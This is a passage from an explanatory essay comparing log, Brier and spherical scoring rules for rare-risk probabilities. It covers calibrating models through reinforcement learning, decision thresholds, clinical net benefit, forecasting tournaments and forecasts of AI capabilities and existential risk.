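Antunes and colleagues also describe a problem that matters for rare errors. After training, developers often divide a model's logits by a constant, the temperature, chosen to minimize the log loss on a separate set of cases. If the model gets every one of those cases right, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the rescaled model becomes almost certain of everything. A model with a 1% risk of error on each case has a 37% chance of getting 100 cases in a row right. Antunes and colleagues therefore set a lower limit on the temperature and report when the data could not determine it.

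### Noise in the reward

Even with a fine enough scale, reinforcement learning may not teach a model to report small risks accurately, because the difference in reward between a good report and a bad one can be tiny compared with other variation in reward. For example, if a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and half of its answers are right, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5.

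Suppose the true risk of error is 1%, and training compares the reward for reporting 1% with the reward for reporting 0.1%. If unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 affects each comparison, the better report has a 95% chance of earning the higher average reward after (1.645 × 0.5 ÷ gain)² comparisons, where the gain is the difference in expected reward between the two reports.

| Reward | Average gain from reporting 1% | Comparisons needed |
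|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.000081 | 100 million |
| Correctness minus log | 0.0141 | 3,400 |
| Correctness minus 0.188 × log | 0.0026 | 96,000 |
| Hybrid | 0.0140 | 3,400 |

The log and hybrid losses also vary a good deal by themselves, because a confident error is rare and draws a large penalty. Including that variation raises their figures to about 4,100.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 for 500 steps with 512 outputs each, or 256,000 outputs in total. At one comparison per output, the Brier reward would need about 400 such runs. The log reward with the safe multiplier would need less than half a run, and the hybrid fewer than ten steps. These figures are optimistic because they count only answers with a 1% risk of error. If such answers were a tenth of the total, training would take ten times as long. But a model can also learn about one level of risk from its results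 at others, which could shorten training.

The Brier reward's disadvantage comes almost entirely from the unrelated noise. If training compared the two reports on the same graded answers and nothing else affected the reward, it would need about 1,300 answers under Brier and 700 under log. Giving two forecasters the same questions has the same effect.

Developers can often remove the noise in this way. Once a program has graded an answer, the formula gives the reward that every possible confidence would have earned. A developer who fixes the answer first, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did, could score them all at once instead of only the one the model happened to state.

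Antunes and colleagues explain the advantage for a model that picks from a list of options. Suppose the model draws one option at random according to its own probabilities. Its reward is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that option. On average, reinforcement learning with this reward changes the model in the same direction as training directly on the Brier loss, but each draw adds noise.

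If the right option has a reported probability of 0.1%, half of the average correction comes from the one draw in 1,000 that picks it. Direct training applies the whole correction every time. But it requires knowing the right option, and sometimes a developer learns only whether the chosen option was right. For instance, sending a letter to the wrong office doesn't reveal the right one. Direct training also leaves the Brier score's corrections for small risks as tiny as in ordinary supervised training.

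Wrong grading can't be fixed by a better score or more data. The studies of stated confidence graded many answers with a program that compared their wording with a reference answer, and such a program can reject a correct answer that uses different words. Every proper score then rewards the model for including the chance of a grading mistake in the risk of error it reports, as happens in forecasting when outcomes are recorded wrongly.

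## Which score's tail weight matches the cost of a missed catastrophe?

Many errors in a reported probability do no harm because they don't change what anybody does. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents all the damage from a catastrophe that would otherwise cost 10,000. If the risk is p, doing nothing costs 10,000p on average, so the precaution is worth taking when p is above 1/10,000, or 0.01%. This action threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the cost of the catastrophe.

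Suppose the true risk is 0.1% and a model reports 0.005%. A user who trusts the report takes no precaution and faces an expected cost of 10. A user who knew the true probability would have paid 1 for the precaution. If the model instead reports 52% for an event with a true probability of 50%, the user takes the precaution either way, so the error adds no cost.

| | True 0.1%, reported 0.005% | True 50%, reported 52% |
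|---|---|---|
| Extra cost to the user | 9 | 0 |
| Log penalty | 0.0020 | 0.00080 |
| Brier penalty | 0.00000090 | 0.00040 |
| Spherical penalty | 0.00000045 | 0.00057 |

The log score penalizes the dangerous error 2.6 times as much as the harmless one. The Brier score penalizes the harmless error about 440 times as much as the dangerous one, and the spherical score about 1,250 times as much.

The report of 52% could matter to a different user, one whose threshold for taking the precaution is 51%. If the precaution costs 1, the event would cost this user about 1.96. The report then leads the user to take the precaution, which costs 0.02 more on average than doing nothing. Even for this user, the error costs only about 1/460 as much as the dangerous error cost the first user.

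### Scores as sums over thresholds

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that, apart from a few technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the losses from simple decisions, one for each possible threshold. Reid and Williamson trace the idea to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and loosely compare it to breaking a signal down into simple waves.

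Take a decision with threshold c, and measure all costs as a share of the catastrophe's cost, so that the precaution costs c. If the true probability q and the report p are on the same side of c, the user makes the right choice and the error costs nothing. If they are on opposite sides, the wrong choice costs |q − c| more on average. A user who skips the precaution, for example, has an expected cost of q instead of c. Adding up these costs over all thresholds, with a weight of w(c) for each, gives

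∫ |c − q| w(c) dc, for c between p and q.

In this formula for a proper score's expected penalty, w is the score's tail weight. A heavy tail weight means that decisions with very low thresholds count heavily in the score.

The same sum explains the log score's infinite loss. A user who believes a reported probability of zero never takes a precaution, however cheap it is. If the event happens, skipping the precaution was a mistake at every threshold, and the log score gives the lowest thresholds so much weight that the total loss is infinite. Under the Brier score, the same mistakes add up to a loss of 1.

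In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) checked the relationship in a simulation. Two models estimated the chance that an answer was faulty, and the system sent the answer for human review if their combined estimate was above a threshold. In this setting, multiplying the two models' odds gave the true probability, but averaging their estimates did not. Tammet and colleagues set the cost of releasing a faulty answer at 1 and counted only costs that perfect foresight would have avoided.

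At a threshold of 50%, averaging and multiplying the odds led to the same decisions. At 20%, the loss per answer was 0.182 for averaging and 0.165 for multiplying the odds. The researchers then weighted the extra loss from averaging at every threshold by the log score's tail weight and added up the results. The total, 0.0891 bits, matched averaging's excess log loss to four decimal places.

### What each score assumes about costs

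*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that there is no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper score over the others. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) uses Schervish's result to argue that the right score depends on the decisions a person expects to face. The weight at each threshold should equal the density of decisions there multiplied by their stakes.

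Suppose every precaution costs 1. A threshold of c then corresponds to a catastrophe that costs 1/c, so a lower threshold means higher stakes. If f(c) is the density of thresholds, the matching weight is f(c)/c. Conversely, a score with weight w(c) implies a threshold density of c × w(c).

Near c = 0, the log score's weight is about 1/c, which matches thresholds that are spread evenly. The Brier score's weight is constant and the spherical score's is nearly constant, so both match a threshold density proportional to c, where low thresholds are rare. If catastrophe sizes are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, the threshold density is proportional to 1/c and the matching weight is 1/c², which is the weight of the Itakura-Saito loss.

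The table applies these densities to catastrophes that cost 10 to 10 million times as much as the precaution. The middle column shows how much the number of decisions falls each time the catastrophe's cost rises tenfold.

| Score | Weight near zero | Decisions become rarer by a factor of | Share with a catastrophe costing over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, spherical | Constant | 100 | 1 in a million |
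| Log | 1/c | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Boosting score | 1/c^1.5 | 3.2 | 1 in 33 |
| Itakura-Saito loss | 1/c² | 1 | 1 in 2 |

Anyone who uses the Brier score to judge forecasts is therefore acting as if decisions like the one at the start of this section almost never come up. The log score's assumption seems reasonable for a large company whose hazards are mostly minor. For a regulator that deals only with disasters, even the log score probably gives too little weight to low thresholds.

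A weight can also be too heavy. Parulekar and Liu allow any positive exponent in their weights, including ones well above 2. If precautions all cost the same, a weight of 1/c³ fits catastrophes whose sizes are spread evenly in absolute terms, with as many costing between 1 and 2 million as between 9 and 10 million. That might describe some regulators' work. But a weight of 1/c⁶ fits a user for whom about 94% of decisions concern catastrophes at least half as costly as the largest possible. Such a user almost knows the threshold already and could use it directly.

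The log score looks better if the catastrophe's cost is fixed and the precautions vary. The stakes are the same at every threshold, so the matching weight is the density of thresholds. Suppose an explosion at a plant would cost $100 million, and the possible precautions range from a $10,000 inspection to a $10 million shutdown. If their costs are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, the thresholds are spread the same way, from 0.01% to 10%, and the log score's weight of about 1/c is right. The Brier score fits precautions whose costs are spread evenly in dollars from nothing to $100 million, so that only one in 10,000 would cost less than $10,000.

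So the choice of weight depends both on the size of the catastrophe and on whether the decisions differ mainly in the harm they could prevent or in the cost of preventing it.

No real user needs the heavy tail weight to continue all the way to zero. In Levinstein's example of a house fire, a 1% risk calls for a very different insurance decision from a 0.01% risk, so the log score is roughly right in that range. But risks of one in a million and one in ten million are practically the same. If the house is worth $500,000 and no precaution worth considering costs less than $5, the lowest risk at which a precaution is worth buying is one in 100,000, and differences below that never change a decision.

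With the weight 1/c², a cut-off of this kind, meaning a largest possible catastrophe, also keeps the total cost of needless precautions finite. Without one, every report above zero would trigger precautions against ever larger and less likely catastrophes, and the total cost of the needless precautions would be infinite. This is why the Itakura-Saito loss has no lower limit when the user knows only the outcomes.

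### Evidence from medicine

Doctors face the same problem when a missed disease is much worse than an unnecessary treatment. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, imagined patients having cancer surgery, 20% of whom have cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, while leaving the cancer there leads to a recurrence. They considered removing the nodes when the risk of spread is at least 5%, which implies that a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary removal.

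They compared a sensitive test, which detects 95% of cases but gives a false alarm for half of healthy patients, with a specific test, which detects 50% of cases but gives a false alarm for only 5% of healthy patients. They measured practical value by net benefit, which is the share of patients correctly treated minus, at this threshold, 1/19 of the share treated unnecessarily.

| Policy | Missed cases per 1,000 | Unnecessary operations per 1,000 | Brier score | Net benefit |
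|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 10 | 400 | 0.41 | 0.169 |
| Specific test | 100 | 40 | 0.14 | 0.098 |
| Operate on everyone | 0 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.158 |
| Operate on no one | 200 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The Brier score ranks the specific test first and operating on everyone last. Net benefit ranks the sensitive test first and places operating on everyone above the specific test.

These Brier scores treat each test result as a forecast of 0% or 100%, which exaggerates the difference between the tests. Assel and colleagues also scored each result as a forecast equal to the share of patients with that result who have the disease. That share is 32% after a positive result and 2.4% after a negative one for the sensitive test, and 71% and 11.6% for the specific test. The specific test still has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139.

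With these probabilities, however, the specific test does less harm than it appears to in the table. A negative result leaves a risk of 11.6%, so a surgeon who knows this and has a threshold of 5% will operate anyway. That means operating on everyone, which raises the test's net benefit from 0.098 to 0.158. The sensitive test is still better, but by 11 correctly treated patients per 1,000 instead of 71.

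The log score doesn't correct the ranking. With the same probabilities, its average loss is 0.393 for the specific test and 0.418 for the sensitive one. The sensitive test leads to better decisions at thresholds between 2.4% and 20%, and the specific test does at thresholds between 20% and 71%. The log and Brier scores both put enough weight on the higher range of thresholds that the specific test scores better. The two tests tie exactly under the boosting score, and a weight of 1/c² favours the sensitive one.

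Assel and colleagues found a similar problem with miscalibrated models. One model overstated every patient's odds of disease by a factor of 2.7, and another understated them by the same factor. The understating model had the better Brier score, 0.154 against 0.171. But at the 5% threshold its net benefit was lower, 0.148 against 0.158, and below that of operating on everyone. The understating model also has the better log score, by about 0.02. The two models again tie on the boosting score, which penalizes errors in the odds equally in both directions.

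The disease in these examples affects one patient in five, so the examples are only indirect evidence about very rare events. But they show that the log score's extra weight near zero can be too small even at a threshold of 5%. Assel and colleagues also cite a real study of Zika infection, in which a test that detected 81% of cases had a much worse Brier score than one that detected 29%. The more sensitive test gave many more false alarms, so whether it is more useful depends on how harmful a false alarm is.

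Assel and colleagues say they use the Brier score themselves in the early stages of building a model, but they object to using it to decide which test or model doctors should use. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, recommends reporting a measure such as net benefit alongside it, because the Brier score ranks models, on average, by how close their predicted probabilities are to the true ones rather than by clinical usefulness.

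In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) found that the F score, which machine-learning researchers often use to evaluate yes-or-no classifications, shares this weakness with the Brier score. In a cancer example, the usual version of the F score favoured a more specific test, while net benefit favoured the most sensitive one.

Other researchers have tried to build the costs into the score. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) does this for the Brier score, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) does it for the log score. Flores and colleagues argue that the log score covers too wide a range of thresholds to be clinically useful. It gives thresholds between one in a million and one in 100,000 as much total weight as thresholds between 1% and 9%, although few doctors would use the lower range.

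They propose asking experts for a lowest and a highest plausible value and clipping reports at both ends. They put the limits on how common the disease might be, which has the same effect as limiting the thresholds. Within the limits, their score keeps the log score's weight. Suppose the user facing the 10,000-unit catastrophe sets limits of 0.001% and 1%. Reporting 0.005% for a true risk of 0.1% still has a penalty of 0.0020, but reporting 52% for a true probability of 50% now has none, because both are clipped to 1%. This score suits the user better than the ordinary log score, though clipping would make it useless for comparing election forecasts.

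### When the threshold is known

A user who knows the threshold needs to know only which side of it the risk is on. In the opening example, the threshold is 0.01% and the true risk is 0.1%, so a report of 2% would be harmless, while a report of 0.005% would leave the user unprotected and cost them 9. Yet the 2% report has an expected log penalty of 0.0162, eight times that of the 0.005% report, and its expected Brier penalty is 400 times as large. A developer who used either score to choose between these two reports would therefore choose the harmful one.

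Serafini and colleagues suggest that the log score may suit systems that raise an alarm when a probability crosses a threshold, because overconfidence could lead to deaths. The log score discourages reports of zero, but it can still give a better score to a report on the wrong side of the threshold, as in the example.

Flores and colleagues point out that a model can support the best decisions at a known threshold even if its reported risks are badly wrong, as long as each is on the same side of the threshold as the true risk. The matching score puts all its weight on that threshold. It gives one fixed loss for a needless precaution and another for a missed event, and is proper but not strictly proper.

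With a threshold of 0.01%, this score gives reports of 0.02% and 50% the same loss whether or not the event occurs, so the forecaster has no incentive to distinguish between them. But if the precaution's price rises from 1 to 100, the threshold rises to 1%, which lies between the two reports, and the user needs to know which is right.

Merkle and Steyvers describe a family of scores for users who know the threshold only roughly. The weight is concentrated around a chosen threshold, with a wider spread when the costs are less certain. These scores are strictly proper, but when the spread is very narrow, they barely distinguish between reports that are far from the threshold.

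Schervish's result must also be applied with care when a precaution can prevent the event. Levinstein assumes that the user's action doesn't affect whether the event happens, as when somebody takes an umbrella in case of rain. But a plant manager who repairs a faulty valve after a warning may prevent the failure. The records then contain a high reported risk followed by a safe year, and every proper score penalizes the warning as if it were a false alarm.

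## Which score is safer for rare failures and dangerous capabilities?

The log score is usually recommended when the main danger is that forecasters will dismiss a catastrophe. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose it for tournaments about threats to human survival. They write that forecasters who give zero probability to something that then happens can still recover under the Brier score, but never under the log score. Machete answers the complaint that this is too harsh by pointing to Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that never gives a possible event zero probability. After 299 safe plants, it puts the next plant's chance of failure at 1 in 301.

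In practice, the log score's infinite loss rarely occurs. If a tournament asks 100 questions about independent risks of 0.1% each, there is a 90% chance that none of the events happens. In that case, a forecaster who reported zero for every question does better under all three scores than one who reported the true probabilities. A tournament therefore sacrifices little by limiting the loss with a 0.1% floor on reported probabilities.

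Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock add that no score helps people who can't reason about such small probabilities. They suggest practicing with probabilities below 1% and using diagrams to break an unlikely event into steps. For example, three steps with chances of 10%, 5% and 2% give an overall chance of 0.01%, which few people would arrive at directly.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also describe a dispute over whether scores for such tournaments should be proper. Some scholars want a heavier penalty for underestimating existential risks, while others fear that improper scores would ruin the field's credibility. Karger and his colleagues favor proper scores and would leave it to policymakers to give missed catastrophes extra weight. But they assume that proper scores penalize overestimates and underestimates symmetrically. A proper score with a steep enough tail weight would penalize underestimates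 more heavily and still reward honest forecasts.

### Training on records that contain errors

The main argument for the Brier score is that the penalty for a single outcome can't exceed 1, so a clerical error or freak accident can't decide the result by itself. In reinforcement learning, a bounded reward is also harder to game.

The limit on the loss keeps a single error from dominating a forecaster's total only if the record also contains uncertain questions. Someone who reports a one-in-a-million chance of failure for each of 1,000 safe plants has a total Brier loss of about a billionth. If a clerk wrongly records one of those plants as having failed, the total rises to about 1, nearly all of it from that mistake.

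No proper score stops a model from learning errors in the recorded outcomes. Suppose the true risk of failure is 0.01%, and 0.1% of safe cases are recorded as failures. The recorded failure rate is then 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001, or about 0.11%, and every strictly proper score rewards reporting that rate. A fully trained model would therefore report about 11 times the true risk. If the user takes precautions when the risk exceeds 0.05%, the errors alone would trigger them.

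The log score penalizes a forecaster who ignores the recording errors and reports the true 0.01% more heavily than the Brier score does. Measured against the faulty records, the forecaster's expected log penalty is 0.0016, the same as for misjudging a fair coin by 2.9 percentage points. The expected Brier penalty is the same as for misjudging the coin by only 0.1 points.

When a model is too simple, recording errors in one kind of case also distort its predictions for other cases, and they do so more under the log score. Suppose that the two safeguards do fail independently this time, as the model assumes, and that each fails 1% of the time. The data contain equal numbers of single and joint tests. If 0.1% of the joint tests without a double failure are wrongly recorded as double failures, the fits change as follows.

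| Fit | Single failures (true 1%) | Joint failures (true 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three scores, correct records | 1% | 0.01% |
| Log, faulty records | 1.19% | 0.014% |
| Brier or spherical, faulty records | 1.002% | 0.010% |

The errors are all in the joint tests, but under the log score they also raise the estimate for single failures by almost a fifth. This favours Brier if the extra double failures really are mistakes. If a shared power supply did make the safeguards fail together 0.11% of the time, the log fit would be the one moving towards the truth on joint failures. The records would look exactly the same in both cases, so the choice of score can't show whether the extra double failures are mislabelled or real.

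Subtracting the error rate is risky because the rate has to be known very precisely. A developer who subtracts 0.1% when the real error rate is 0.09% will conclude that there is practically no risk. It is better to check the records of failures, which takes little work because failures are rare. Among 100,000 cases, there would be about 10 real failures and 100 false ones, so only about 110 records would need checking. This wouldn't find real failures that had been recorded as safe. Once the records are checked, the log score is better for training a predictor of rare failures because it corrects small probabilities much faster. The Brier score does less damage to the rest of the model if the records are unchecked, but the model then learns little about the rare cases.

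### Is there a case for the spherical score?

The spherical score is bounded too, but it gives small probabilities even less relative weight than Brier. The only published argument for it that seems to concern rare events is Machete's recommendation for forecasts of extreme inflation, which is meant to avoid overestimates. Nobody appears to have argued for the ordinary spherical score where the main danger is missing a rare failure.

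An adjustable version of the spherical score would do better. In an appendix, MacKay stretches the circle behind the spherical score into an ellipse, which moves the score's greatest weight from 50% to any chosen probability. If that probability is 1%, the expected penalty for the plant model's report of 0.1% when the true risk is 1% is about 120 times the penalty for reporting 49.1% for a fair coin. The ratio is 87 under the log score and 1 under Brier. Unlike the log score, this "elliptical score" never gives an infinite loss.

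Its weight is nearly constant between 0 and 1%, however, so in that range it behaves like a multiple of the Brier score and barely distinguishes one in 10,000 from one in a million. It would suit a user who knows roughly where the action threshold lies. MacKay instead meant to centre the score on the crowd's average forecast in a prediction tournament.

### Ranking forecasters

Most forecasting contests give prizes only to the leaders, as Witkowski and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, and such prizes encourage gambling.

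Awarding a prize only to first place weakens the log score's main advantage, its infinite penalty for giving zero probability to an event that then happens. Suppose 20 questions all depend on whether a war breaks out, which has a 5% chance. A forecaster who reports zero on all of them beats every honest rival 95% of the time. If war breaks out, the forecaster's log loss is infinite, but that is no worse than coming second, since neither wins the prize. MacKay saw this happen in the York football tournament. After the organizers switched from Brier to log, some players still put all their probability on one result near the end and finished with scores of minus infinity.

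*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes the same problem in tests of AI systems. A system that assumes one outcome of an election and bases all its other forecasts on that outcome is more likely to rank first than one that allows for both. Such luck is less likely to last if the tests cover several separate periods.

The paper also warns against ranking forecasters by calibration alone. For example, two forecasters could estimate the chance that each of 100 cardinals will become Pope, treating each cardinal as a separate question. One gives every cardinal 1% and is perfectly calibrated. The other gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to the rest. The second forecast is more useful but worse calibrated. Its total loss is lower under both the log score (3.2 against 5.6) and the Brier score (0.85 against 0.99).

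For rare risks, the log score with a published floor should carry the most weight, because under the Brier score a forecaster's results on other questions can easily hide a bad record on the rare ones. *Pitfalls* recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. Metaculus bases all its scores on the log score, while ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, has used a "Brier Index" since March 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

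### Paying experts

Suppose a company pays an expert $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier loss. If the expert believes the risk is 1%, reporting 0.1% instead loses them only 8 cents on average, so the fee gives them little reason to research the question carefully.

MacKay suggests a different payment for forecasts of earthquakes and other exceptional events. If p is the reported probability, the expert receives the fee times (1 − p) and loses the fee times ln(1/p) if the event happens. This is the score with a tail weight of 1/p, and it raises the same expert's average cost of reporting 0.1% to $14. MacKay's example is a forecaster who raises a report from one in a million to one in ten. With a $1,000 fee, the forecaster gives up about $100 by doing so, but loses a further $2,303 if the earthquake happens, instead of $13,816.

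The difficulty is collecting the money. Because 1 − p + ln p is never above zero, the expert never gains money after an event and usually owes the company money. If the company can't enforce the debt, the expert gets nothing after an event whatever the report was, and so earns the most by reporting zero.

MacKay notes that a payment that depends on the event but not on the forecast leaves the incentives unchanged. The company could therefore set a floor of 0.1% and add $6,000 to the payment if the plant fails. An expert who reported 1% would then receive $990 after a safe year and $2,385 after a failure, and would never owe anything. But this gives the expert a financial interest in the failure, so it is unsuitable for anyone who helps run the plant.

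### Adding caution when deciding

A user can ask for honest probabilities and be cautious when acting on them, instead of choosing a score that favours caution. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer this approach. They argue that if policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should educate the policymakers rather than inflate the forecasts.

A common way to build caution into training is to reduce the average of a model's worst losses and ignore losses below some threshold. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, this makes the score improper. In its example, one class has a true probability of 80% and the other 20%, and log losses below 0.5 don't count. The best report is then 61% and 39%. Reporting 61% for the likely class brings its loss down to 0.5, where it no longer counts, so the model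 can give the other 39% to the unlikely class.

With the same threshold, 39% is also the best report when the true risk is 1% or one in a million. The model's reports are cautious, but readers can no longer use them to tell a serious danger from a negligible one.

Löhr and colleagues instead keep every probability that fits the evidence reasonably well and prepare for the worst of them. The width of this range depends on how many similar cases the model has data on. Suppose the range includes every risk that makes the records at least 5% as likely as the best-fitting risk does. If 30 similar plants have all run safely, the range extends to 9.5%. After 299 safe plants it extends to 1%, and after 30,000 to 0.01%. A user who takes a precaution whenever the worst plausible risk exceeds 0.01% would therefore keep taking it until about 30,000 similar plants had run safely. That may be reasonable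 for a cheap inspection but not for shutting the plant down.

A smaller margin often makes more sense. Suppose the threshold is 0.01% and the model's forecast is 0.005%, but its forecasts are sometimes ten times too low. The precaution is worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that this forecast is ten times too low, because the average risk is then above 0.01%. The margin corrects for known weaknesses in the model, and the user can change it without retraining anything. When forecasts trigger a precaution, choosing this margin well matters more than choosing between the three scores.

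### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb doubts that scored probabilities are useful against catastrophes. In a 2022 paper, he and his co-authors called research on superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, a "masquerade" that used sports-like contests to assess extreme risks. For such risks, they recommended extreme value theory, the statistics of very large events.

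Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the research never had that aim. Its sponsors in US intelligence wanted better answers to questions that would soon be settled, and the question writers chose events they thought had a 10–90% chance of happening. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the superforecasting program's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors and the official control group.

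One view is that forecasters should make the probabilities as accurate as possible and policymakers should decide when to sound the alarm. By rough estimates of their skill, superforecasters would raise a false alarm in 50% of harmless cases in order to catch 84% of real threats, and ordinary forecasters would do so in 67%. Catching 99% of threats would raise those false alarm rates to 90% and 96%.

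These figures don't look encouraging for rare disasters. If one case in 1,000 is a real threat, superforecasters who catch 84% of threats would raise about 600 false alarms for each one they catch, and ordinary forecasters about 800. The figures also come from questions in the middle of the range. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefit of their methods probably falls towards zero as events become rarer, that nobody knows how quickly, and that forecasts of extreme risks need a different score, such as the log score.

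Tetlock and colleagues' best point is that Taleb's approach also needs probabilities. Taleb and co-authors accept that some warnings are frivolous and limit their precautions to risks that could spread through a whole system. But somebody has to judge which stories about such risks are too far-fetched. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough scenario could veto genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. A precaution costing 5% of the damage expected from a pandemic would have been worth taking at 10% but not at 1%.

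### Risks with outcomes that come too late, or never

None of the three scores gives forecasters an incentive to report their true probability of human extinction. Forecasters can be rewarded or penalized only if humanity survives, and in that case a forecast of zero scores best. Even the log score's infinite loss for a wrong forecast of zero has no effect, because nobody would be left to impose it.

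In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and AI experts put it at 3%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* observes that surviving to 2100 would hardly show who was right, and that such small differences may not be worth much effort from the forecasters. If we trusted both groups equally beforehand, survival would raise our confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to only 50.7%. They would score better by 0.026 under the log score and 0.0009 under Brier.

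For the long-run questions, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. In Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's version, skilled forecasters work in separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. If the teams can't collude, a team's best guess at what other careful forecasters will say should be its own best estimate. The results are available within days. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says the organizers also explored bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted others' forecasts accurately.

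Some evidence supports the method. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives on questions with real outcomes. Those who predicted other forecasters' predictions were as accurate as those rewarded by a proper score, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. But those questions could be settled, whereas forecasters may share a mistake about extinction that no outcome will correct. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that agreement between teams doesn't guarantee the truth.

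Reciprocal scoring also needs a way to measure how far a guess is from the other team's median. If the median is 0.4%, guesses of 0.04% and 0.76% are equally far away in percentage points, though one is too low by a factor of ten and the other too high by less than a factor of two. Organizers who pay by squared distance would reproduce the Brier score's weakness, so it would be better to use ratios.

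*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. The participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Under reciprocal scoring, that overestimate would cost them money even if they were right about the risk itself.

### Forecasts of AI capabilities

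Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions about AI now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The last two rows treat each result as a yes-or-no event and score the groups' probabilities.

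| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average log loss | 2.60 | 1.55 |
| Average Brier loss | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Both scores favour the experts, but both groups did worse than if they had reported 50% every time, which would have given a log loss of 0.69 and a Brier loss of 0.25. The four results would favour the experts' probabilities by 65 to 1 if they were independent, but faster progress than expected in language models probably explains all four, so the evidence is much weaker. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by less than 4 to 1.

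The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known outcomes. Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did better than individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risks were all close to zero, so the surprises about AI don't show which group is right about extinction.

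*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a forecast about a more dangerous capability. In it, 46 biology and biosecurity experts predicted that AI would not match top teams of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, and tests then showed that it already had. The report concludes that experts consistently underestimate AI progress in their own fields. The tournament's AI results fit this conclusion, although its participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts' log losses can't be calculated from a predicted date alone, because they depend on the probability each expert gave to an earlier breakthrough. An expert who gave it a 40% chance would have a log loss of 0.9, and one who gave it 1% would have a loss of 4.6.

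Researchers have also begun to ask language models for such probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses them in place of experts to estimate the chances of success in AI-assisted cybercrime. The prompt describes the model as a world-class expert that has been overconfident in the past and whose estimates are well calibrated. This prompt can't replace scoring the estimates against outcomes, which would be hard because some of the scenarios are hypothetical.

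*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared 241 models with 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question. The models' median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' median was 5%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. The models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement isn't evidence of accuracy. Under reciprocal scoring, a model that answered 10% would do well whatever the true risk was.

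How people combine such answers can matter more than which score they use. The researchers' mean answer was 16.2%, about three times their median, so the mean would justify a precaution worth taking only if the probability is above 10%, but the median would not.

No company seems to have released or withheld a model because of any of these probabilities. There appears to be no published case of a developer basing such a decision on a forecast probability of dangerous capabilities or severe failure and later scoring that forecast against what happened.
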